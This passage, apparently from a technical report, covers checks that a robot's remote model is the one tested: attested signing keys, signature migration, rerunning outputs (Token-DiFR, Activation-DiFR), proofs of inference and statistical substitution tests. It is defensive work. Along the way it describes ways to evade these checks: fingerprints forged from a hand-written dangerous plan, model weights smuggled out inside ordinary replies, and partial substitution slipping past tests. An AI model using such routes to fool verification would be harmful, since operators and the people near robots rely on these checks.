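Guan's format allows signed checkpoints within a response, so if the stream breaks off, the client can tell whether the beginning was verified. But a checkpoint in the middle of the forklift instruction would give the robot more reason to trust a dangerous fragment. The server should place checkpoints only where the robot could safely stop reading, such as after a complete function call with all its conditions. Guan's rules forbid checkpoints if a gateway has repackaged the stream, in which case the client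 has to wait for the end of the response.

Waiting is also the simplest policy. OpenGradient's Python library holds back a streamed reply until it has verified all of it, according to *Private Inference*, the company's documentation for a service that reaches outside models through TEEs. This adds no delay when an action chunk arrives as a single message. With a planner, the robot can't start moving until the model finishes writing.

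*The Proxy Knows Too Much* recommends relying on the attested connection, which protects each piece of a response as it arrives. The paper suggests adding signed receipts for anyone who needs a record, because the connection does not leave one.

### Whose key signs

A signature made with an ordinary signing key proves only what the provider claimed. Guan states that it doesn't prove which weights the provider used, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. The operator can still use the signed record as evidence of a false claim. If someone later shows that version 4 produced the output, the provider can't deny having signed a record that named version 3.

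The signature is much stronger evidence if the private key exists only inside an attested TEE and the attestation report covers the signing key, as it covers the connection key. The serving software takes the weight commitment from the files it has loaded. To sign a false record, an employee of the provider would have to change the software, which would change the measurement, or forge the report with a stolen attestation key. The robot checks the report once, when it connects, and then checks only an ordinary signature on each response.

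The operator has to keep the attestation report as well as the responses. The signing key disappears when the machine restarts, and without the report an investigator would have a valid signature from an unknown key.

It also matters which machine contains the TEE. If only the router is attested, the signature shows what the router received from the provider, but the provider could still have used any model. OpenGradient's clients look up each TEE's signing key in a public registry, and the TEE's attestation is checked when it joins the registry. A robot using this service would rely on that earlier check unless it requested an attestation report itself.

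The robot always needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the response. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, describes a signed receipt for each call to a language model and warns against relying only on the key inside the receipt. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a false receipt and include the matching public key.

### Three existing approaches

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, have the hardware produce a new report for every response. They run an AI agent's safety filter inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud. For input *x* and response *r*, the report contains Hash(*x*, *r*), so a single report links the code, the input and the output. They tested this by modifying the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification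 correctly failed every time.

Producing each report took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. If a VLA needed 229 milliseconds to compute a chunk, as in Nishio's example, producing a hardware report for every chunk would lengthen the wait by 43%. Attesting a key once and signing each chunk with it avoids nearly all of this delay.

The report in this design covers the filter, not the model. The agent's text came from GPT-5.1, which ran on another company's computers. A robot maker could use the same method to prove that a collision filter had examined a plan, whichever model wrote it. Jin and colleagues warn that such proof doesn't establish safety. In their tests, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples.

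According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers who use Cohere's Python package receive an attestation certificate in a header of every reply. The certificate covers the policy, processor, GPU and software of the environment that served the response. Cohere doesn't mention a hash of the output, so a saved certificate, as described, would help to show that an approved machine was answering the robot, but not what it answered.

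The certificate's value as evidence also depends on the hardware. Intel signs the result for its own machines, but on AMD machines the customer's own program signs it, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains. The operator can rely on that check, but an investigator who doubts the operator has little reason to accept it.

A more general tool is HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing web requests and replies. The signer lists the parts of the message that the signature covers, and can add a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce. A reply's signature can also cover parts of the request. The standard has no field for a model's weights, but a provider could put the weight commitment and configuration hash in headers and sign those. Gateways can add other headers without breaking the signature. A valid signature may not cover everything important, so the robot also has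 to check which parts are covered.

This standard suits planners better than policy servers. openpi's server sends its chunks over a WebSocket, which opens with an HTTP exchange and then carries messages in another format, so HTTP signatures could cover only the opening exchange. Guan also notes that the standard has no method designed for the pieces of a model's streamed reply.

### Fifty actions at 50 hertz

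Suppose a robot carries out 50 actions a second and each chunk holds 50 actions. If the robot finishes every chunk before requesting another, it needs one signature a second. If it requests a new chunk after every ten actions, as in Nishio's example, it needs five signatures a second. Signing each action separately would require 50 signatures a second and gain almost nothing, since the actions in a chunk arrive together.

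Every implementation of Guan's format must support the Ed25519 signature scheme, which has 64-byte signatures. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is a post-quantum scheme, designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. A signature takes 3,309 bytes in ML-DSA-65, its middle strength.

Ed25519's designers reported that checking one signature took about 273,000 processor cycles. Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, took about 179,000 for the corresponding strength in its designers' tests, which used code tuned for an Intel laptop processor. The table converts both figures to time at 2.6 gigahertz. The figures come from different processors, so they don't show which scheme is faster.

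| Signatures per second | Ed25519: bytes added per second | ML-DSA-65: bytes added per second | Ed25519: checking time per second | ML-DSA-65: checking time per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 3,309 | 0.1 ms | 0.07 ms |
| 5 | 320 | 16,545 | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 50 | 3,200 | 165,450 | 5.3 ms | 3.5 ms |

A complete check takes longer than the signature arithmetic alone. Guan tested a prototype that used Ed25519 on one computer with a simulated model. The median check took 0.495 milliseconds for an ordinary reply and 1.491 milliseconds for the slowest of five cases, a streamed reply that an intermediary had repackaged. Even the longer time is less than a tenth of the 20 milliseconds between two actions.

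Guan's test didn't involve camera images, which a robot also has to hash. At 300 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for a processor without special hashing instructions, 0.78 megabytes would take 2.6 milliseconds. The robot can do this while it waits for the reply, so the hashing needn't delay any movement.

The size of an ML-DSA signature is more noticeable. A chunk of 350 numbers at four bytes each takes 1,400 bytes, less than half the size of the signature. With the full record and an ML-DSA signature, the reply grows to 4,893 bytes and needs about four network packets instead of one. The reply is still much smaller than the images the robot uploads for each chunk. An operator who wants a small safety controller to check the signatures instead of the robot's main computer should test both schemes on the controller, because it may be far slower.

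### When the signature scheme has to change

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in code that a developer could correct. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Ed25519 isn't one of those standards, and readers can't tell from the statement whether the findings affect it.

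Both companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same switch. The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

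Robots can easily become equipment of that kind, because an industrial arm installed this year may still be working in 2038. Some of its cryptography is easy to replace, because the program that checks signed responses and the program's list of trusted keys are ordinary software.

Keys fixed in hardware are much harder to change. A security chip supports only the schemes its maker built in, so changing the scheme may mean replacing the chip. Many computers also have start-up code in permanent memory, which no update can rewrite. This code checks the operating system's signature against a public key fixed at the factory. An attacker who could forge that signature could install an operating system that skips every later check.

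The robot's owner can't replace the attestation hardware in the data centre either. If a TEE signs responses with ML-DSA but the chip signs its attestation report with an older scheme, an attacker who breaks the older scheme can forge a report for their own key.

The operator has to install new signature-checking software while the old signature scheme still works. The robot accepts the new software because the update is signed with the old scheme, so once someone has broken that scheme, the robot can't distinguish a genuine update from a forged one.

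Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also called for crypto-agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system. Signed responses therefore need a field that names the scheme. The robot should take its list of acceptable schemes from the operator's protected settings and never from the response, because an attacker who can forge old signatures would name the old scheme. During the changeover, the server can sign each response with both schemes and the robot can require both signatures, so that an attacker has to break both schemes. The two signatures together take 3,373 bytes.

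Newer schemes can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the result is very easy to check, because the attack recovers keys from a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and anyone can run the code. The attack is a good reason to build robots that can switch signature schemes, though it isn't evidence against ML-DSA.

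If someone breaks a signature scheme in 2034, stored signatures dated 2027 no longer prove who wrote a response, because anyone could have forged and backdated them. To keep old records useful, the operator can send a hash of each day's log to an outside timestamping service and have the service renew the timestamp with a newer scheme before the old one fails.

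## Recomputing outputs on a trusted copy

A provider that signs a response naming a particular model can't later deny having named it. Someone who has that model's weights can check whether the name was right by running the model again on the same input and comparing the outputs. This verifier might be the operator, an auditor or the provider's own staff. They also need the settings and an exact record of what the robot sent and received.

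### Why two honest runs disagree

A test that requires identical outputs can fail even if nobody has cheated, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A model sums thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is processing. The same request can therefore give slightly different numbers at different times.

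A language model writes one token at a time. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

Special GPU code can fix the order in which numbers are added, so that the same model on the same kind of hardware always gives the same result for the same input. An operator that runs its own policy servers could use such code and require recomputed outputs to match exactly. This is much harder for a provider that uses several kinds of hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on four families of chips, each with its own software, according to a company video that Willison transcribed.

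Most services also pick tokens at random, favouring more likely ones, so two honest runs can differ completely. But a computer generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines all the numbers after it. If the server and the verifier use the same seed, they draw the same numbers, and honest runs differ only because of rounding.

### Scoring each token

Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR on this idea. A language model gives each possible token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The serving software then chooses one. The test works like this:

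1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed.
2. For each position in the reply, the server uses the seed to draw a random number *gᵢ* for every token. It picks the token with the highest total *zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*, where *T*, the temperature, sets how much the randomness counts.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into the trusted copy together. This gives the logits for every position in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than writing the reply token by token.
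4. The verifier draws the same random numbers and finds the token *v* that the trusted copy would have picked.
5. If the server sent token *c*, the score is *δ* = *z*(*v*) − *z*(*c*), using the verifier's totals. It is zero when the two tokens match.
6. The verifier caps very large scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose a planner is completing "navigate to the" at temperature 1. On the trusted copy, "table" has a logit of 4.9 and a random number of 0.4, "shelf" has 5.0 and 0.2, and "door" has 1.0 and 0.1. The verifier adds each pair and picks "table", which has the highest total, 5.3. The score is the gap between that total and the total for the word the server sent. It is 0.1 for "shelf", which rounding could explain, and 4.2 for "door", which is much harder to explain.

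Exact-match verification is simpler. The verifier reruns the request with the same seed and records only whether each token matches. Karvonen and colleagues found this method less informative because it counts "shelf" and "door" as equally wrong.

With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidate tokens. A provider therefore has little room to change a reply unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary replies. The checks run on a separate server with its own hardware and software, so an attacker who controls the main server doesn't also control the checks.

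A robot needs a stricter test than this, because a single token can matter. If "left" and "right" are nearly tied, an attacker can choose between them and still get a low score.

### What the experiments detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 2,000 chat prompts to generate about a million tokens from each model in each of nine configurations. The honest configurations ran at 16-bit precision on one or four GPUs, either H200s or A100s. In the others, the team quantized the weights to 4 bits, stored the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed.

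Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. The ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They use a stricter version that counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. Even a 1% rate can be a nuisance, because an operator who tests one batch an hour from each of 100 robots would get about one false alarm an hour.

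Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of intermediate results was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Small changes take many tokens to detect because a slightly altered model usually writes the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time, and a matching token is no evidence of a change.

The verifier's hardware also matters. The test could reliably detect the higher temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B when both sides used the same set-up, but not when the team pooled honest results from different GPUs. For that model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the outputs about as much as the 8-bit storage did. The operator has to decide whether to accept such a difference, but for a robot it is safer to treat the new software as a change and retest.

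A verifier can do without the seed and just measure how probable the server's tokens are under the trusted copy. But the team defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average score matched the original's. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens because it compares activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A large model has thousands of them at each position, too many to send with every reply. The two sides therefore use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which compresses a long list *a* of activations into a short list *f* = *Pa*. Each number in *f* is a weighted sum of all the numbers in *a*. Two lists that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression.

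The server sends its compressed activations *f* with its reply. The verifier reruns the model, compresses its own activations to *f̂* and measures the distance *d* = ‖*f* − *f̂*‖. Different weights produce a larger distance than rounding does, even if both models write the same token. This method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens.

The fingerprints are small. On matching hardware, about 0.3 bytes per token was enough to detect the 8-bit storage at an AUC of 0.999. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, detection took 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for *TOPLOC*, an earlier fingerprinting method.

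Activation-DiFR doesn't show whether the model wrote the reply. An attacker who wants to misdirect a robot could write a dangerous plan by hand, feed it through the correct model and send the resulting fingerprints, which would match. A provider wouldn't save money this way, because it would still have to run the full model. Because of the risk of misdirection, the operator of a planner should use Token-DiFR as well.

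### Rerunning a movement that starts from noise

Karvonen and colleagues worked only with language models. The procedure below extends their idea to VLAs and is an extrapolation, not a tested method.

A VLA such as π0.5 generates an action chunk by starting from an array of random noise, *A₀*, and turning it into a movement in small steps. With *N* steps, an observation *o* and a network *F*, each step computes

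*Aₖ₊₁* = *Aₖ* + *F*(*Aₖ*, *k*, *o*) / *N*,

and the last array is the chunk. All the randomness is in *A₀*. If the verifier has the same noise, observation and weights, it should get the same chunk apart from rounding.

The robot could send a seed with each observation, but different software can turn the same seed into different noise, so sending the noise itself is safer. Nishio's chunks contain 350 numbers, so this would add only 1,400 bytes to each request. The robot should choose the noise, because a dishonest provider could otherwise try thousands of noise arrays and keep the one that produced the movement it wanted.

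The verifier would rerun single chunks from the recorded images, not the whole task. Bukhari and colleagues found that whole episodes can end differently on different GPUs. This probably happens because small differences grow as the robot moves and sees a slightly different scene. Such differences can't build up when both copies receive the same recorded image.

The operator has to decide how far apart two chunks may be. Joint angles are easy to compare, but the same error matters more at some joints than at others. On an arm with a reach of 80 centimetres, an error of half a degree moves the gripper by 7 millimetres if it occurs at the shoulder, but by less than 1 millimetre if it occurs at a wrist joint 10 centimetres from the tip. The verifier could instead calculate the gripper's path from each chunk and set the tolerance in centimetres. That would miss an elbow that swings towards a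 person while the gripper stays on course, so it makes sense to check both the joint angles and the gripper's path.

If the commands are small displacements, the verifier should add them up before comparing. An error of 0.2 millimetres per step becomes a centimetre after 50 steps.

To set the tolerance, the operator could run a few thousand recorded requests on every approved type of GPU and measure how much the correct model's chunks differ. They could then test the tolerance against a known small change, such as SGLang's padding option, and tighten it if the change goes undetected.

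Some chunks from the correct model may still differ widely from the trusted copy's. If the arm can go round a cup on either side, a rounding difference in an early step might lead the two copies to choose different sides. A single large mismatch would therefore justify rerunning the request on another machine, but it wouldn't prove substitution. But almost any change to the weights would shift many of the 350 numbers slightly, so verifying a VLA might take far fewer outputs than verifying a language model, though someone would have to measure this.

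### Who has the weights, and how many requests to rerun

A robot maker that trained its own VLA and rents GPUs already has the weights, and anyone can download an open model. Karvonen and colleagues used the open weights of Llama 3.1 8B to check outside companies that serve it. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token and the verifier needs no seed. A dishonest provider could serve the full model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. An operator can avoid this by sending all of a planner's requests at temperature zero, if the planner works well that way.

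Providers of closed models are unlikely to give customers the weights, but they can rerun their own traffic, which would catch accidental errors. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A provider could also deposit a copy of the model with an auditor, who would need expensive GPUs and very good security. The auditor should first rerun requests from the operator's test log to confirm that the deposited model is the one the operator tested.

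The number of requests to rerun depends on how often the provider might cheat. If the provider substitutes a fraction *q* of the replies and the verifier reruns *n* at random, the chance of rerunning at least one substituted reply is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. In Nishio's example, the robot requests a chunk every half-second, or 7,200 an hour. Rerunning 1% of an hour's chunks, or 72, takes about 16 seconds of GPU time.

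| Share of replies substituted | Reruns for a 95% chance of including one | Time at 72 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 | Less than a minute |
| One in 50 | 149 | 2 hours |
| One in 1,000 | 2,995 | 42 hours |

These figures assume that one rerun identifies a substituted chunk. Checking a planner takes more than one, because Token-DiFR averages over hundreds of tokens. If each function call is 25 tokens long, 300 tokens cover 12 calls. A 4-bit copy that answered only one call in fifty would barely change the average.

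The robot should choose at random which chunks to check, after each reply arrives. The provider then can't behave well only on requests it knows will be checked, and the robot can immediately delete the images for the chunks it didn't choose. At a 1% sampling rate, though, a single altered chunk has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

The robot has usually moved by the time the verifier catches a substituted chunk. Rerunning a chunk takes about as long as computing it the first time, so waiting for the result would roughly double the 229 milliseconds in Nishio's example. An operator who has a trusted GPU free for every request could let that GPU control the robot. Rerunning every chunk makes more sense with two independent hosts, neither of which the operator fully trusts. The robot would send each observation to both at once and move only if their chunks agreed.

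### Proving the computation

Cryptographic proofs of inference could solve the problem of closed weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The proof represents the model as a huge set of equations linking the committed weights, the input and the output. The server answers random challenges about these equations, and its answers will almost certainly be inconsistent if any equation is false.

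A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that the equations hold but reveals nothing else about the weights. Unlike a hardware report, it doesn't depend on a chip maker's secret key, and an investigator can check it years later. The operator still has to record the weight commitment during testing, because the proof shows only that the output came from the committed model.

The drawback is speed. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them, so the system suits only open models. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system timed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of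 Inference* (2026), and a system from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, including the prompt | 93 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random samples of one response's computation | 450 seconds |

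All four systems prove the outputs of language models, so any figure for VLAs is an estimate. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long to prove Qwen2.5-32B's output as its own serving software took to compute it, and about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit serving. At those ratios, proving a chunk that takes 229 milliseconds to compute would take roughly 9 to 21 seconds, but the chunk covers only 2.5 seconds of movement. The robot would also have to check the proof, and checking took 19 seconds on one processor core for Qwen2.5-32B.

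FlashProve and Sable also require the provider to convert the original model to integer arithmetic and serve that version, because their proofs work with whole numbers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. An operator who wanted such proofs for a robot would have to test the integer version from the start.

Song's system avoids the conversion by accepting ordinary arithmetic within a rounding tolerance and proving only random samples of it. But with the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass the check. The check can therefore catch a provider that always serves a cheaper model, but not one that changes a single waypoint.

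### Verifying before the robot moves

Spot checks can be fast enough to finish before the robot moves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the server commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying took 12.4, while producing a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. A different model would probably give wrong values along most paths, but checking a single path could easily miss a small change elsewhere. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and contains some of the weights, so a provider of a closed model would probably not allow many.

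For open models, *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a client with a weak computer check all of a server's matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work of running the model. Suppose the server claims that multiplying a matrix *M* by a list of numbers *x* gives *y*. The client could choose random numbers *r* and compare *r*ᵀ*y* with (*r*ᵀ*M*)*x*, which almost never match if *y* is wrong, but computing *r*ᵀ*M* takes as long as the original multiplication. *Maverick* instead encodes *M* in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error in *y* over many positions, so the client only needs to check a few chosen at random. The client computes the rest of the model itself.

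With a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, a laptop received and verified 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU handled 24 to 33. At those rates, a planner's 25-token function call would take between one and four seconds, plus the time to process the prompt. That may be acceptable for a robot that chooses a new step every few seconds. But the tests used a one-gigabit connection, and a robot on busy warehouse Wi-Fi would probably wait longer.

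## Testing identity from the model's behaviour

An operator who can't get a trusted copy of a closed model can still compare its recent answers with the ones it gave during testing. The provider doesn't have to cooperate with this behavioural test or even know about it. However, the test requires many answers and gives a probability rather than a proof.

Simpler methods don't work well. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. A system prompt could also make other models claim to be Llama. Ordinary benchmarks were not much better, since an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.84% on a test of general knowledge and the original scored 78.17%.

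### Baselines, false alarms and power

A behavioural test needs samples from the endpoint, which is the address the operator wants to check, and from a reference the operator trusts. The reference can be a local copy for an open model, or the developer's own service for a closed model bought through a reseller. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that the reference can also be earlier samples from the same endpoint, which is the comparison a robot's operator most needs.

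Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the corresponding probability for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q* for every prompt in the test. The operator calculates the difference between the two sets of replies and rejects the null hypothesis if it is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects an unchanged model, and its power is the probability that it rejects a changed one. The operator chooses the false-alarm rate, often 5%, and the power then depends on the size of the change and the number of replies. A test with 30% power against a certain substitute will pass that substitute 70% of the time, so a pass may be only weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

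With hourly tests, a 5% false-alarm rate means more than one false alarm a day. If the robot stops only when a second test on fresh replies also fails, false alarms fall to about one every 17 days, assuming the two results are independent. But a changed model then has to fail both tests to be detected, so a 70% chance of detecting it falls to 49%.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the similarity of replies within each set with their similarity across the two sets. The similarity score *k* counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. For one prompt,

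MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)],

where *p* and *p*′ are two independent replies from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the endpoint, and E means the average over many such pairs. With several prompts, the operator averages the results.

Suppose a planner always answers "table" or "shelf" when asked where to look for a cup. It answered "table" 80% of the time during testing, but now does so 50% of the time. Two replies from testing match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two current replies match with probability 0.5, as do a reply from testing and a current one. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the planner still answered "table" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

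With a limited number of replies, the estimate is rarely exactly zero even if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance:

1. The operator calculates the MMD between the old and new replies.
2. They mix the old and new replies to each prompt, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the MMD again.
3. They repeat this shuffle about 1,000 times.
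4. They find the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. If this share, the *p*-value, is below 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis.

This works because, if one model wrote all the replies, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the MMD with the real labels should look like any of the MMDs with shuffled labels.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked models to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, with an average of ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The test's median power against quantized and watermarked versions of five models was 77.4%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, they detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

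They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The replies from 11 endpoints did not match those from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The MMD was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on a programming test, so a rejection is a reason to retest a robot but doesn't show that it has become worse at its job.

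### Ranking one reply among a hundred

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, which a provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt. Their method requires a local copy of the model but, unlike the Token-DiFR test of Karvonen and colleagues, no shared random seed. It works like this:

1. The operator sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and gets one reply to each.
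2. The local copy writes 100 replies to each prompt.
3. The operator scores every reply. At each position, the local model lists all possible tokens from most to least likely, and a token's rank is its place in that list. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks, so a reply with many unlikely words scores high.
4. For each prompt, the operator calculates *r*, the share of local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, with a random number to break ties.
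5. They check whether the 100 values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is just one more sample from that model and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. A different model tends to choose words that the local copy considers unlikely, which pushes *r* towards 1. To measure the unevenness, the operator sorts the *n* values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

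*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *rᵢ*)².

With four prompts, the evenly spread values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, the lowest possible result. The values 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. Chance produces a result above 0.46 less than one time in 20, so the operator would reject the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the MMD test at 100 requests each. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The rank test was more powerful against three of the other four quantized copies. It was also less affected by a trivial formatting difference. One provider left out the space at the start of each reply, and the MMD test rejected that provider's endpoint every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. A missing space in a planner's reply makes no difference if the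 robot's software ignores it.

### When only some replies come from another model

Cai and colleagues found two serious weaknesses in tests of this kind. One is that the tests can miss subtle substitutions. The MMD test detected an 8-bit copy of the smaller of two Llama models less than 20% of the time, even when the copy answered every request. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

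The other weakness is random substitution, in which the provider uses a different model for only some requests. With a larger model, the MMD test could detect an 8-bit copy that answered every request, but when the copy answered only 20% of them, the test detected it about 5% of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate. These results are part of the reason Cai and colleagues prefer TEEs.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) address both random substitution and the differences between honest providers. Two companies can serve the same weights with different temperatures, repetition penalties or default system prompts. A test that tolerates all these settings may lose its power. When the researchers calibrated the MMD and rank tests this way, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

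API-TAIL scores each reply separately, using a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is *sₜ* = −log *pₜ*, where *pₜ* is the probability the local copy gave it. From the probabilities of all the other tokens, the operator can also calculate the surprisal to expect at that position, *Hₜ*, and its variance, *vₜ*. The score of the whole reply is

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*vₜ*).

A reply that is typical of the model scores near zero. A provider's choice of settings moves most scores in the same direction, while a substitute model adds a few replies with very high scores. The test therefore uses the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shared movement, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, the researchers ran the same procedure on local replies under 16 to 19 honest configurations and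 used the limit that the strictest one required. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an endpoint failed if 8 or more of 200 replies scored above 3.

The team collected 143,955 replies. They classed 26 endpoints as honest, based on the providers' information and a short test, and the false-alarm rate on these endpoints never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and also needed two to eight minutes on a GPU. The table shows how often such an audit detected a substitute that answered 10% of the requests.

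| Model requested | Model that answers 10% of requests | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

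The test performed worst when the substitute was the previous version of the requested model, hosted by the model's own developer. With longer replies, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. This matters for robots because a silent update usually replaces a model with a closely related one.

Mei and colleagues have therefore answered the objection about random substitution for clearly different models with open weights, but not the one about quantization. Their test deliberately accepts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as honest configurations, and endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed almost every audit of short replies. A customer checking a bill may accept that, but a quantized VLA's success rate can fall by several percentage points when the lighting or camera angle changes. A robot's operator would have to treat any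 precision other than the tested one as a change, and find a test sensitive enough to detect it.

### How many answers the robot acts on first

If a server substitutes 10% of a planner's answers and the operator needs 200 answers for a test, the robot will have acted on about 20 substituted answers before the test gives a result. If the planner makes a decision every five seconds, collecting the 200 answers takes about 17 minutes.

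The real number is usually higher, because the first test may fail to detect the substitution. At 69% power, the operator needs about 1.4 tests on average, and the robot acts on 29 substituted answers. At 33% power, it acts on about 60.

An operator with 50 robots on the same endpoint can combine their answers and reach 200 in 20 seconds, after four decisions per robot. This is much faster, but the fleet has still acted on about 20 substituted answers by then.

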